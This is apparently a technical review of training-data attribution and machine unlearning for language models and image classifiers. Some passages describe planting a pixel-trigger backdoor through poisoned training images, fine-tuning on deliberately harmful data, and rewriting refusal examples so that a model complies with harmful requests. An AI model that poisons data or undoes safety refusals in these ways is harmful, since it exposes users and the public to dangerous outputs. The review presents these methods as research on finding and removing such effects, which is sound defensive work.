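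Four of the properties were grammatical. For instance, the models had to prefer "There are few cars" to "There are all cars", or "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself". The facts were relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The largest training sets were 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text and, for facts only, 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The researchers used gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC to rank a sample of about five million sentences by how much more each favoured the right answer than a wrong one. They compared these methods with BM25, a standard keyword search that scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

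The table gives the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that had the property, for the best of the three influence methods on the models with the most training data.

| Property | Best influence method | BM25 in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | up to 86% | worse |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% | about equal |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | up to 51% | worse |
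| "The boy hurt himself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, openly licensed text | at most 35% | worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | worse |

Keyword search (BM25) was perfect for "himself" because the word itself identifies examples of the pattern. The comparison on facts is unfair to BM25 because subtracting the right and wrong answers' scores cancels the words they share. If the answers differ only in "France" and "Germany", this leaves a search for "France" alone. BM25 did much better when the researchers ranked sentences by the right answer only. K-FAC was the best method for grammar and TrackStar for facts, while plain gradient similarity was usually the worst.

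The low figures for facts may be due as much to how models learn facts as to the methods. For each fact that the full model knew, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence they could find that named both entities, as well as sentences that named only one, if that entity was fairly rare. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the data fell by only 3.7 percentage points from 18.8% on the openly licensed text, and by 3.2 points from 20.5% on Wikipedia. The models therefore kept most of their accuracy without the sentences they would seem to have learned the facts from.

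The filtered model lost more facts than the net change shows. On these figures, the full Wikipedia model got about 660 of the supported facts right. The filtered model got 261 of those wrong, but got roughly 160 others right. Some gains came from the deletions, because a model trained on few mentions of "Warsaw" is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Even so, about 400 of the 660 facts survived. The filter may have missed sentences that used unusual names, and the model may have guessed some answers from related facts. In either case, deleting a fact's obvious sources would often fail to remove it.

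Many of the high-ranking sentences without the property were still related to it. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact named only one of its entities, and 19% named both. Other top results were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked high because the researchers scaled every gradient to the same length, which favours short texts.

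Retraining experiments confirm that such indirect evidence can matter. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* covers 15 grammatical phenomena and language models with 67 million weights. For each phenomenon, the researchers set aside the sentences that showed it directly, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the data), and retrained from the same starting weights with the data in the same order. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than when they deleted similar random sentences. Deleting 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 reduced accuracy less than deleting the most influential ones. An influence ranking can therefore identify groups of sentences that a model depends on, even when a reader would not have connected them with the behaviour.

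### From single outputs to behaviours

People often want to trace a general tendency, such as flattery, to training data, rather than one answer. A single answer is a poor query for this because it also contains incidental topics and phrases. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers can often find a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait. Concept Influence replaces the gradient of a query's loss in the influence formula with the gradient of the activation along that direction.

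One test answer recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. For this answer, ordinary influence functions picked out training data about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence picked out data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, most of it from the harmful part of the training set.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion weights on four data sets in which half of the examples were deliberately bad, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. Such data can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Removing the top-ranked examples and fine-tuning again made the models substantially less "evil", as judged by another language model. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four data sets. Fine-tuning on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model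 behave worse than fine-tuning on all of them.

A much simpler method compares each example's activations with the trait direction and computes no gradients. It was 20 times as fast, but it sometimes failed when the bad examples, such as arithmetic mistakes, were only distantly related to the trait being tested. It gave the best results on a real dataset of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning on the whole dataset raised the "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100, while fine-tuning on the 5% that the method ranked safest raised it only to 0.8, without reducing the model's ability to follow instructions.

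An ordinary classifier may be better than attribution at finding toxic examples. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods. The gradient method LESS, used on a Llama model with 1 billion weights, scored 0.70 out of 1 for finding them. Its score dropped to 0.48 when the harmless data included polite refusals of toxic requests, which look similar to the unsafe examples. The score of WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe content, dropped only from 0.83 to 0.82. No method scored best on all of the benchmark's tasks.

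### Deleting and rewriting influential examples

Deletion works less well when nobody has planted the behaviour in the data. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to reduce broad habits that OLMo models had acquired in fine-tuning, such as using bold type or telling users "your feelings are valid". They removed the data that various attribution methods identified as the source and retrained, but most of the habits hardly changed. A reader's quick replication, posted in the comments on the article, suggested that removing the bold type from the right examples helped, so the choice of data may explain part of the failure.

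In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested separately how the choice of training examples and the way of changing them affect a model's behaviour. They studied one behaviour, declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer, in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to find the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should support this behaviour most and the 2.5% that should oppose it most. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or rewrote only their answers. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and did not reliably work better than doing the same to random examples. Rewriting the answers had strong effects in the intended direction, generally larger than those of rewriting random examples.

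They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2. The original model scored 0.84 on HarmBench, a test of such refusals. It scored 0.83 after they deleted the examples that attribution ranked as supporting refusal most, and 0.81 after they deleted random ones. When they instead rewrote the answers in the top-ranked examples to encourage compliance, the score fell to 0.42, compared with 0.63 when they did the same to random examples.

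An influence ranking can show a developer where to put new training signals. But rewriting answers teaches the model something new, so its success does not prove that the original answers caused the behaviour. For data removal, the relevant test is deletion, which mostly failed in these experiments. A likely reason is that the remaining examples, or the pretraining data, taught the same habits. In Kowal and colleagues' synthetic sets, the bad half was the main source of the behaviour, so removing it could have more effect.

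### Disagreement, random seeds and groups

Different attribution methods often identify different documents as responsible. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model's measure of similarity in meaning, or shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed somewhat, but rankings based on gradients barely correlated with rankings based on similarity in meaning. This pattern was similar across models. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim, which is a serious weakness if attribution is used as evidence in a dispute.

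MAGIC fixes the random seed, which is the right approach for explaining why one existing model behaves as it does. Retraining gives different results from run to run, so predicting its outcome requires averaging scores over several seeds. Each extra seed requires another training run and another replay. Sindlinger and colleagues used only one seed for each model, so their percentages might change if someone repeated the study.

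Removing a group of examples can have a different effect from the sum of removing each one alone. Near-copies of a text each have a low influence, so adding up their scores underestimates the effect of removing them all. The LDS rarely detects this error, because a random 1% of the data includes both members of a given pair only about once in 10,000 draws. The effect of removing a random group is also harder to predict when the group is large. On the image classifier in Chen and colleagues' study, MAGIC's LDS fell from 0.91 with 1% of the data removed to 0.78 with 5% removed.

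### Text matching

Text matching searches the training data for passages that match a model's output. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models, finds long stretches that appear word for word in the training data, and shows the documents containing them. It is fast enough to use during a conversation because it searches an index of the text instead of computing gradients.

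A text match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the document influenced the answer. Matching can also miss text that did influence the answer, such as a passage in another language or a sentence with a related grammatical structure.

Many tests of attribution have favoured text matching because the documents that support a fact tend to share words with the question. Jiao and colleagues removed this advantage by replacing names in the training texts, for example "Microsoft" with "Google", so that the model learned false facts. On the 1-billion-weight Llama model, the top 50 results then contained 24% of the relevant texts with BM25, a text-matching method, and 58% with gradient similarity. Comparing the model's internal states, which takes much less computation than gradients, found 55%. On an 8-billion-weight model, gradients and internal states both found 63%.

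### Who can trace what

Each approach requires a different degree of access to the training data and the training run.

| Approach | Access needed | Largest scale so far | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | Training data | Whole pretraining sets | Copies of the model's wording |
| Gradient scores such as TrackStar | Training data and weights | Model with 8 billion weights and its whole pretraining set | Documents that probably support an output |
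| MAGIC | Data in its original order, saved training states, exact settings | Fine-tuning of a model with 2 billion weights | Effect on one query of removing a small part of the data |
| Retraining | Training data, code and computing power | Pretraining of small models, fine-tuning of models with 8 billion weights | Effect of removing a chosen group of examples |

A developer that has kept its data and training records can use all four approaches on a fine-tuning set. For the pretraining of a large model, it can list likely sources, but confirming them by retraining would cost millions of dollars. Outside researchers can do similar work on open models such as Olmo, whose developers publish the training data along with the weights. If a company releases only the weights, outsiders can compute gradients but have no training documents to compare them with. An author or regulator who can only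 chat with a commercial model cannot use any of the four approaches. They have to obtain the data, perhaps through a court, or fall back on membership inference.

How well attribution works also depends on what is being traced. A distinctive passage that the model repeats word for word is easiest to trace, because a search of the data will find the copies. An unwanted behavior can often be traced to a small fine-tuning set if a limited group of examples introduced it. For a widely known fact or a general skill, even perfect attribution would return a very long list of documents.

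## Three aims that are all called unlearning

A developer who has a complete list of the documents behind a behaviour still has to decide what the model should be like without them. Researchers use the word "unlearning" for three different aims, and a method that achieves one can fail at the others.

Suppose a language model's training data contain 40 articles on how to make a poison, and the developer has found 25 of them. Data removal means turning the model into one trained without those 25. The resulting model might still give the recipe, which it could have learned from the other 15. Knowledge removal means turning the model into one trained without any of the 40, even though the developer can identify only 25. Suppression means stopping the model from giving the recipe, whether or not its weights still contain it.

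### The model to match

Triantafillou and colleagues define data removal and knowledge removal by the model that the result should match. As before, D is the training data, S the forget set and A the training procedure. If U is the removal method, which starts from the trained model A(D), then

data removal: U(A(D), S, D) ≈ A(D without S)

knowledge removal: U(A(D), S, D) ≈ A(D without S_full)

S_full is the set of all training examples of a topic or behaviour, and S contains the ones somebody has found. The sign ≈ means that the distributions of possible models on its two sides are hard to tell apart. If S contains every example, the two aims are the same.

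Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, write data removal as a limit on a distance:

distance(models from U, models retrained without S) ≤ τ

A tolerance τ of zero gives exact removal. The distance can be measured on the models' weights or on their answers to a chosen set of prompts. In both cases, the model is compared with a retrained one.

The target of suppression is a rule about outputs, not another model to match. The rule might be that the model should almost never give the recipe in reply to a certain range of prompts. A developer can lower the probability of particular texts, scramble the model's internal representation of a topic, overwrite one fact with another, train the model to refuse, or put a filter around it. Someone also has to choose where the rule stops, because the training data don't determine this. For example, a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of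 France may or may not be allowed to say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

The two papers assign the word "unlearning" to different aims.

| Aim | Model to match | Term in Triantafillou and colleagues | Term in Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data removal | Retrained without the forget set | Untraining | Machine unlearning |
| Knowledge removal | Retrained without every example of the topic | Unlearning | Machine unlearning only if the forget set lists every example |
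| Suppression | None | Outside their definitions | Suppression, obfuscation, editing, refusal or filtering |

Knowledge removal makes sense only if a model trained without some definable set of examples would lack the knowledge. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude very general abilities such as edge detection (finding the outlines of objects), because a model can learn it from many kinds of image. They also note that researchers working on large language models often don't know what was in the training data, so the "forget set" in an experiment may contain texts the model was never trained on.

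### Shared facts and examples without influence

A newspaper and Wikipedia both describe an earthquake in Tokyo, in different words. If the newspaper has its article removed, the model should lose the article's wording but still know about the earthquake. In *DUSK*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a test for this from 120 invented professors. They wrote five documents about the professors in different styles, such as an interview and a list. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document has 12 more of its own. After correct removal of one document, the model should no longer reproduce its sentences or know its 12 professors, but it should still know the other 108. Most of the nine methods they tested could remove the wording, but often failed to erase knowledge of the 12 professors without damaging what the model knew about the shared 60.

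By contrast, when the aim is knowledge removal and the model has to forget one of the shared professors, S_full includes that professor's profile in all five documents.

Correct data removal sometimes barely changes the model. A typical cat photograph has a memorization score close to zero and little effect on how the model handles other images, so a model retrained without it behaves almost exactly like the original. For data removal, leaving the model untouched is therefore better than making it fail on the photograph. But if the photograph is in the forget set because someone wants the model to know nothing about cats, the model has to change a great deal.

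The same contrast arises with differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single example can affect the model. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that removing one example from such a model requires no action, even if the model can still answer questions about the topic correctly. The limit is looser for groups. In the simplest version, one example can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, and k examples by at most e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, the factor is 1.1 for one example but about 22,000 for 100 examples, so the limit no longer justifies doing nothing when many examples must be removed.

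### A skill learned from unauthorized reasoning traces

Reasoning traces are the steps a model writes out before giving an answer. Yoon and colleagues consider a company that trains its model on another company's traces without permission. The model becomes generally better at mathematics, and the company has to remove the effect of the traces. The model could refuse every question that appears in the traces, reproduce none of their text, and still keep the mathematical skill it gained from them.

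Data removal requires the model to be as good at mathematics as one retrained without the traces. Suppose the model solves 80% of new problems and the retrained model solves 60%. Removal must then lower the model's score to about 60%, even though this makes it less useful. If the retrained model also solves 80% because it learned the skill from other data, the skill can stay. The test has to use new problems because problems from the traces only show whether the model can still answer those particular problems. Knowledge removal is a poor fit for this case because the goal is not a model that knows no mathematics.

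AI companies have begun to make accusations of this kind. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their own models. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies in a joint advisory. That month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract reasoning that its models do not show to users. In such disputes, usually only the accused company would have the data needed to build the retrained model.

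### Corrupted data of which only part is known

An attacker can plant a backdoor by slipping manipulated examples into data that a developer collects from the web, and the developer is unlikely to find them all. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested this situation with small image classifiers. In one experiment, they took 500 of 50,000 training images, turned a few pixels in the bottom right corner white, and gave all 500 the same label. This taught the model to give that label to images with the white patch.

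The researchers then retrained the model as if the developer had found and removed only some of the 500 images. Removing less than 80% of them brought no improvement, because the remaining hundred or so were enough to keep the backdoor working.

Perfect data removal therefore does not help this developer, because the retrained model is corrupted too. The developer needs a model trained without any of the 500 images, so this is a case of knowledge removal. Researchers can build that model in an experiment because they planted the images themselves, but a real developer cannot.

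One method, selective synaptic dampening, did better than retraining. It shrinks the weights that matter far more to the known bad images than to the rest of the data. It removed the backdoor when the developer had found only 50 of the 500 images, although it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 9 percentage points. In a second experiment, in which the researchers swapped the labels of half of the cats and dogs, it failed completely. Goel and colleagues found that a few weights were far more important than the rest for the backdoor, whereas the confusion between cats and dogs involved many weights.

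This suggests that success depends on how regular the corruption is and how much of it the developer has found. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) varies both, with corruption that ranges from random label errors to a trigger that always leads to the same label. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) assume that the developer no longer has the training data, only a few new examples of the same kind of corruption. Data removal isn't defined in this case because there is no forget set. Their method trains the model briefly on the new examples to make the problem worse, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting change from the weights.

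### Why removal and suppression cannot replace each other

Bogen and colleagues argue that removing data does not guarantee outputs free of the content. Their argument has three premises:

1. A developer can remove only separate, identifiable pieces of training data.
2. A generative model can also produce things that are in none of its training examples, by combining patterns from many of them.
3. The remaining data may contain enough of these patterns to recreate the removed content, and a user can supply missing details in the prompt.

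A model retrained without the data may therefore still produce the content. For example, CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. Its training data included no unlicensed copyrighted images of the character, but it did include people's own photographs from places like Disney World. The third premise also applies to private facts. If a user types in a person's age and address, a model trained on no data about that person might still infer their health from the records of similar people.

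A developer could respond by deleting more, but to be sure of removing Spiderman, they might have to delete everything about comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue. In the retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues, which used text, deleting only exact copies of the memorized passages removed 0.05% of the training tokens and left many of the passages recoverable. The strictest filter stopped nearly all of the completions, but it removed 31% of the tokens.

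The argument shows what can happen, but not how often. It is less convincing for another of Bogen and colleagues' examples, a deleted telephone number. A retrained model could produce the number by chance, as it could any other, but if the number appeared nowhere else in the training data, the model would have no information connecting it with its owner.

The argument in the other direction, that suppressing outputs does not remove data, is shorter:

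1. Data removal requires a model that matches one retrained without the data.
2. A filter leaves the weights exactly as they were. Training a model to refuse changes the weights, but does not aim at those of the retrained model.

So the absence of the content from a model's outputs is not evidence that the data's influence is gone, as the example of the model that keeps its mathematical skill shows. Suppression can even require a company to keep the data. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise him, so its developer will probably need pictures of him to train it.

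### Objections and replies

For many purposes, it is enough to keep the content out of the system's output. A leaked address or a dangerous recipe usually does harm only when someone reads it. Suppressing output takes far less compute than retraining and does not require the training data. It can also block content that a retrained model would still produce from other sources. Bogen and colleagues write that output suppression often seems to be what the interested parties really care about.

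Yoon and colleagues agree that suppression is often sufficient when the only goal is to control outputs, but they argue that it does not remove skills learned from the data, and that rephrased questions or a little further training can bring the content back. Suppression also does not help someone who objects that a company used their data without consent. The risk of recovery depends largely on who has the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can maintain its filters and repair them when they fail, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filters.

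Critics also object that the retrained model is unavailable, because retraining a large model costs too much and the original data or training code may be gone. Methods that use only the trained model and the forget set have a deeper problem, because the two may not contain enough information to determine what retraining would produce. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) illustrates this with a simple learner that finds the smallest positive example in its data and accepts every number from there upwards. The positive examples 3, 5 and 9 give the rule "accept from 3", and so do 3, 8 and 9. Without the 3, the correct rule is "accept from 5" for the first data set and "accept from 8" for the second. A method given only the old rule and the number 3 cannot determine which new rule is correct. To handle every possible unlearning request, the model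 would have to store information that ordinary training discards.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, found a related problem in language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned copies of each model on the same four data sets and varied only when the copy saw one of them, a set of refusals to harmful requests. They then tried to remove the refusals with gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on them. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the average log probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 if the refusals had come first and by only 2.9 if they had come last. Retraining without the refusals would have taken every copy of this model through the same three data sets in the same order, so all the copies had the same target, and gradient ascent cannot have matched it in every case.

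Yoon and colleagues reply that data removal remains a distinct goal even when it is hard to achieve. Researchers can compare their result with a substitute, such as a smaller retrained model, a repeat of the fine-tuning stage alone, or a copy saved before the model saw the data, as long as they explain how it differs from a full model retrained without the data. Without a substitute, they should claim a different aim, such as non-disclosure. The results of Radić and colleagues and Yu and colleagues are compatible with this reply. They show that certain methods that use only the forget set cannot succeed in general, but a developer who has kept the rest of the data, or who planned for deletion before training, has other options.

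Even if someone could build the retrained model, it might not behave as anyone wants. It may invent an answer because it has lost the evidence for the right one, or give the unwanted answer anyway because other documents contain it. In the backdoor experiment, the retrained model was still dangerous. Yoon and colleagues accept the first two points but regard them as separate from data removal, which isn't meant to make the model accurate or stop it from answering. Someone who wants the model to decline a question wants it to follow a policy, and should test whether it does. This distinction answers the objection to the definition, but it also means that data removal alone will disappoint many of the people who ask for it.

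The last disagreement is over whether to keep the word "unlearning", which is already in wide use, and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues object that these phrases do not distinguish a method's input from its result. A method that receives ten specific documents may change nothing, remove the influence of those ten, or erase a whole concept, and "data unlearning" could describe all three. Yoon and colleagues would accept qualifiers if each came with a fixed guarantee and a fixed model for comparison. That is probably the most practical solution, because the two papers' own proposals conflict. Triantafillou and colleagues treat using a few examples to erase a topic as the central case of "unlearning", while Yoon and colleagues would give it another name. A claim such as "matches a model retrained without these 25 articles" is clear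 under either vocabulary.

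## Exact removal, and removal with a mathematical guarantee

The surest way to remove 25 articles exactly is to retrain the model without them. Removal is exact when the resulting models have the same probability distribution as models retrained without the articles. Giving the same answers to a limited set of prompts is not enough, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*.

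Retraining takes nearly as much computation to remove one article as to remove a million. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining a model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens took 512 GPUs three days, or about 37,000 GPU-hours. Removing a single 1,000-token article by retraining would mean processing the other 999,999,999,000 tokens again. Developers can avoid some of this work by organising the training so that each example affects only part of it. They can also accept a model that differs slightly from the retrained one, if they can prove how small the difference is.

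### Training in shards and slices

The best-known way to limit how much training a deletion affects is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, from Bourtoule and colleagues. The developer

1. splits the training data at random into equal parts called shards, with each example in only one;
2. trains a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models;
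3. feeds each model its shard in slices, training on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, and saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) before adding each new slice;
4. answers a query by running all the models and taking a majority vote or averaging their probabilities.

To delete an example, the developer finds the shard that contains it, reloads the checkpoint saved just before its slice was added, and retrains from there without the example. The other models were not trained on the example, so they don't need retraining. The guarantee depends on the developer following this procedure, because nobody can confirm the removal by inspecting the weights.

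With 20 shards, one deletion means retraining one model, which is 5% of the original work. If K requests arrive together and fall on random shards, the average number of shards affected is

20 × (1 − (19/20)ᴷ)

For 20 deletions this gives 12.8 shards, and for 100 it gives 19.9, which means retraining nearly everything. Handling 20 requests one at a time would be worse than handling them together, because retraining one-twentieth of the model 20 times adds up to a full retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the savings disappear at about three requests per shard. With 20 shards that is 60 requests, which by the formula affect 19.1 shards.

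Slicing saves less retraining. With four slices, the four training stages use one, two, three and four slices of data, for a total of ten. Deleting an example from the last slice means repeating only the final stage, which uses four slices of data. Deleting one from the first slice means repeating every stage, which uses all ten, and the average over the four slices is 7.5. With more slices, this average falls toward two-thirds of the total, so slicing speeds up a single deletion by a factor of at most 1.5 on average.

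Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards of 50 slices each. On a set of shopping records, handling 8 deletions took less than a quarter of the time of full retraining and lowered accuracy by under 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of photograph, handling 39 deletions was only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and the share of photographs whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points. Each ImageNet model trained on only about 64 photographs per category. Starting from a model pretrained on public data reduced the loss of accuracy, but then only data used in the later training can be deleted quickly.

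Sharding works poorly for large language models. Each of the 20 models would learn from only a twentieth of the text, and all 20 would have to run for every token of every answer. If each model had 7 billion weights at two bytes each, the 1,000 checkpoints would take up 14 terabytes. Popular texts also have copies in many shards, so removing one such text can affect most of the models. Lizzo and Heck consider the approach rarely practical for large language models because it requires so much storage and a special training pipeline that has to be in place from the start.

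The guarantee also assumes that deletion requests do not depend on the published models. That assumption fails if someone makes a request because a chatbot repeated their address. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) restores a guarantee for such requests by drawing the shards independently of one another.

### Modules that a developer can drop

Deletion is simpler if the developer knows in advance which data might need to be removed, such as one publisher's archive, and keeps everything learned from that data in a separate part of the model. Shi and colleagues built FlexOlmo this way. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many layers contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a router selects which experts process each token.

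Training starts with a public model. Each data owner adds one expert to a copy of it, freezes the copied weights, and trains the expert and its row of router weights on their own data. The developer combines all the experts and router rows into one model. To remove a data set, the developer deletes its expert and its router row, which takes no training.

The full version has 37 billion weights and covers seven data sets besides the public one, including news, code and Reddit posts. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but barely changed most other scores.

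In a smaller test with four data sets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of compute and 51.5 with twice as much. Keeping the data separable therefore reduced performance little, if at all, for a given amount of compute.

One optional step weakens the guarantee slightly. After combining the experts, the developer can tune the router on public texts that a classifier picks for their resemblance to the private data. Because the classifier is trained on the private data, the router rows that remain after a deletion may carry a faint trace of the deleted set. Without this step, the average score is 51.3.

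Removal also works only for whole data sets. To delete one news article, its owner has to retrain the news expert, whose training took 50 billion tokens. If the article is in the public data, the developer has to retrain the public model and then every expert built on it.

Lighter designs keep the main model fixed and train a separate adapter (a small set of added weights) or a separate prompt on each part of the fine-tuning data. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes two such systems from 2025, S3T and LMEraser. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) uses model merging, which averages the weights of copies fine-tuned on different data sets. To remove one data set, the developer averages again without its copy. Merging can reduce accuracy more than using separate experts does. In Shi and colleagues' four-set test, a plain average of the models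 scored 39.6, only 2.7 points above the public model.

### Replaying a logged training run

A developer who wants a single model with no shards or modules can log the training run in detail and repeat part of it. Abdullah X recorded which examples went into each batch, the random seed, the learning rate and the step number. To delete examples, the program reloads the last checkpoint from before any of them appeared and reruns the rest of the training. It replaces the deleted examples with blanks that have no weight in the loss, so the other examples keep their positions.

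The test continued training Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion weights, on about 20,000 passages. Replaying that training without a random 5% of the passages produced a model whose weights all matched, bit for bit, those from a separate run that had left out the same passages. The log took up about 4 megabytes, but a single checkpoint took 11 gigabytes.

Replay saved almost no time in this test, taking 3,136 seconds against 3,183 for the original run, because it has to start from the earliest deleted example. For m deletions at random positions in a single pass through the data, replay has to repeat about m/(m + 1) of the run on average, even with a checkpoint at every step. That is half the run for one deletion and 95% for 20, compared with 5% and 64% for sharding.

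Replay is more useful when the unwanted data came late in training. In a run with a smaller model, deleting examples from near the end required repeating 41% of the steps. The exact match also depends on using the same hardware and software. Abdullah X tested it only on single processors, but developers train large models on thousands.

### What an (ε, δ) guarantee means

Certified removal allows a small difference from retraining but requires a proof of how small it is. As before, D is the training data, S the forget set, A the training procedure and U the removal method. For every collection T of possible models,

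Pr[U(A(D), S, D) is in T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D without S) is in T] + δ

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. T might be "all models that complete this sentence with Anna's address". If 10% of retrained models fall in T, then with ε = 0.1 at most about 11% of the models after removal do, plus δ. With ε = 1 the limit is 27%. The allowance δ covers rare failures and is usually tiny, such as 0.00001. If both are zero, removal is exact.

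The definition also limits how confidently someone can tell whether a model came from retraining or removal. Suppose the two are equally likely beforehand. If δ is 0, no inspection of the model can make the person more than 52.5% sure when ε is 0.1, or more than 73% sure when ε is 1. With ε = 50 they could be practically certain, so the guarantee is worth very little.

Even when a removal method provably brings the weights close to those of a model retrained without a record, they can still reveal that the record was used. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a linear model in which one weight is exactly zero unless a certain record was in the training data. If a removal method shrinks this weight only to 0.001, anyone who sees it can tell that the record was there. Certified methods therefore add random noise to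 hide the remaining difference.

### A Newton step plus noise

Guo and colleagues developed a method for linear classifiers such as logistic regression. It first moves the weights close to where retraining would put them, using a Newton step:

new weights = old weights − H⁻¹ × gradient

The Hessian H and the gradient are those of the total loss on the retain set, evaluated at the old weights. The Hessian in the influence formula, by contrast, still includes the deleted example.

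This step gives the exact answer for the fitted mean from earlier. Without the 30, the gradient at 10 is 20 and the curvature is 4, so the new value is 10 − 20/4 = 5. One step is enough because the curvature of a squared loss is the same everywhere. Guo and colleagues note that the step is also exact for all least-squares regression, so removal needs no noise and ε is 0.

In logistic regression the curvature changes along the way, so the step lands slightly off the minimum. A small gradient remains, and its direction can reveal something about the deleted record. When the inputs have length 1 or less, the size of this leftover is at most

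1 / (λ² (n − 1))

where n is the number of examples and λ the strength of a penalty on large weights. With 10,001 examples and λ = 0.1, the limit is 0.01.

To hide the leftover, the developer adds a random term to the loss before the original training. In the mean example, the term is b × m, where b is a random number and m is the fitted value. It moves the minimum for the four remaining numbers from 5 to 5 − b/4. Suppose an imperfect removal with b = 0 gives 5.1. Perfect retraining with b = −0.4 also gives 5.1. If 0 and −0.4 are almost equally likely values of b, an observer who sees 5.1 can't tell which of the two happened. The noise has to be large compared with the leftover, and the possible leftover grows with every deletion, so after enough requests the developer has to retrain anyway.

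Later work found two situations in which the necessary noise becomes a serious problem. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) reports that when a model has many weights relative to its data, one Newton step leaves such a large error that the noise damages the rest of the model. A second step greatly reduces the noise. The other situation is when the forget set is not a random sample, for instance because all of one hospital's patients withdraw. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that most existing methods then add far too much noise.

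### Why the proofs need convexity

The proof for linear classifiers, like the influence formula, assumes a bowl-shaped loss surface, so the original and retrained models cannot end up in different valleys. The penalty on large weights keeps the sides steep enough that a small leftover gradient means a small distance from the bottom. The proof also needs a known limit on how fast the curvature changes, because that limit determines the Newton step's maximum error.

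Deep networks break this assumption, so no general bound on the error of a Newton step is available for them. One workaround is to train every layer but the last on public data and apply the method only to the last layer. But, as Bourtoule and colleagues point out, the guarantee then doesn't cover the public data.

### Noisy fine-tuning of neural networks

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) drops the Newton step and assumes nothing about the shape of the loss. Its main method first shrinks the weights if their overall length is above a limit, then fine-tunes the model on the retain set, capping the length of every gradient and adding noise at every step. The limit on the weights means that the original model and a retrained one start within a known distance of each other. The gradient cap limits how much farther apart they can move, and the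 noise gradually makes the remaining difference harder to detect. Once the difference is hard enough to detect to satisfy the chosen ε and δ, ordinary fine-tuning restores the lost performance.

The proof compares the result with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps. The certificate can therefore hold even if both models are useless, so checking whether the model still works requires a separate test.

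Koloskova and colleagues removed a random 10% of the data from two image classifiers, one with 4,000 weights and one with 20,000, at ε = 1. The 20,000-weight network took 10 passes through the data to recover to 40% accuracy, compared with 18 for retraining from scratch. Reaching 50% took 23 passes compared with 30, a smaller advantage. They also tested a still larger network, keeping its publicly trained lower layers fixed. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, their method took 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy, and retraining took 34.

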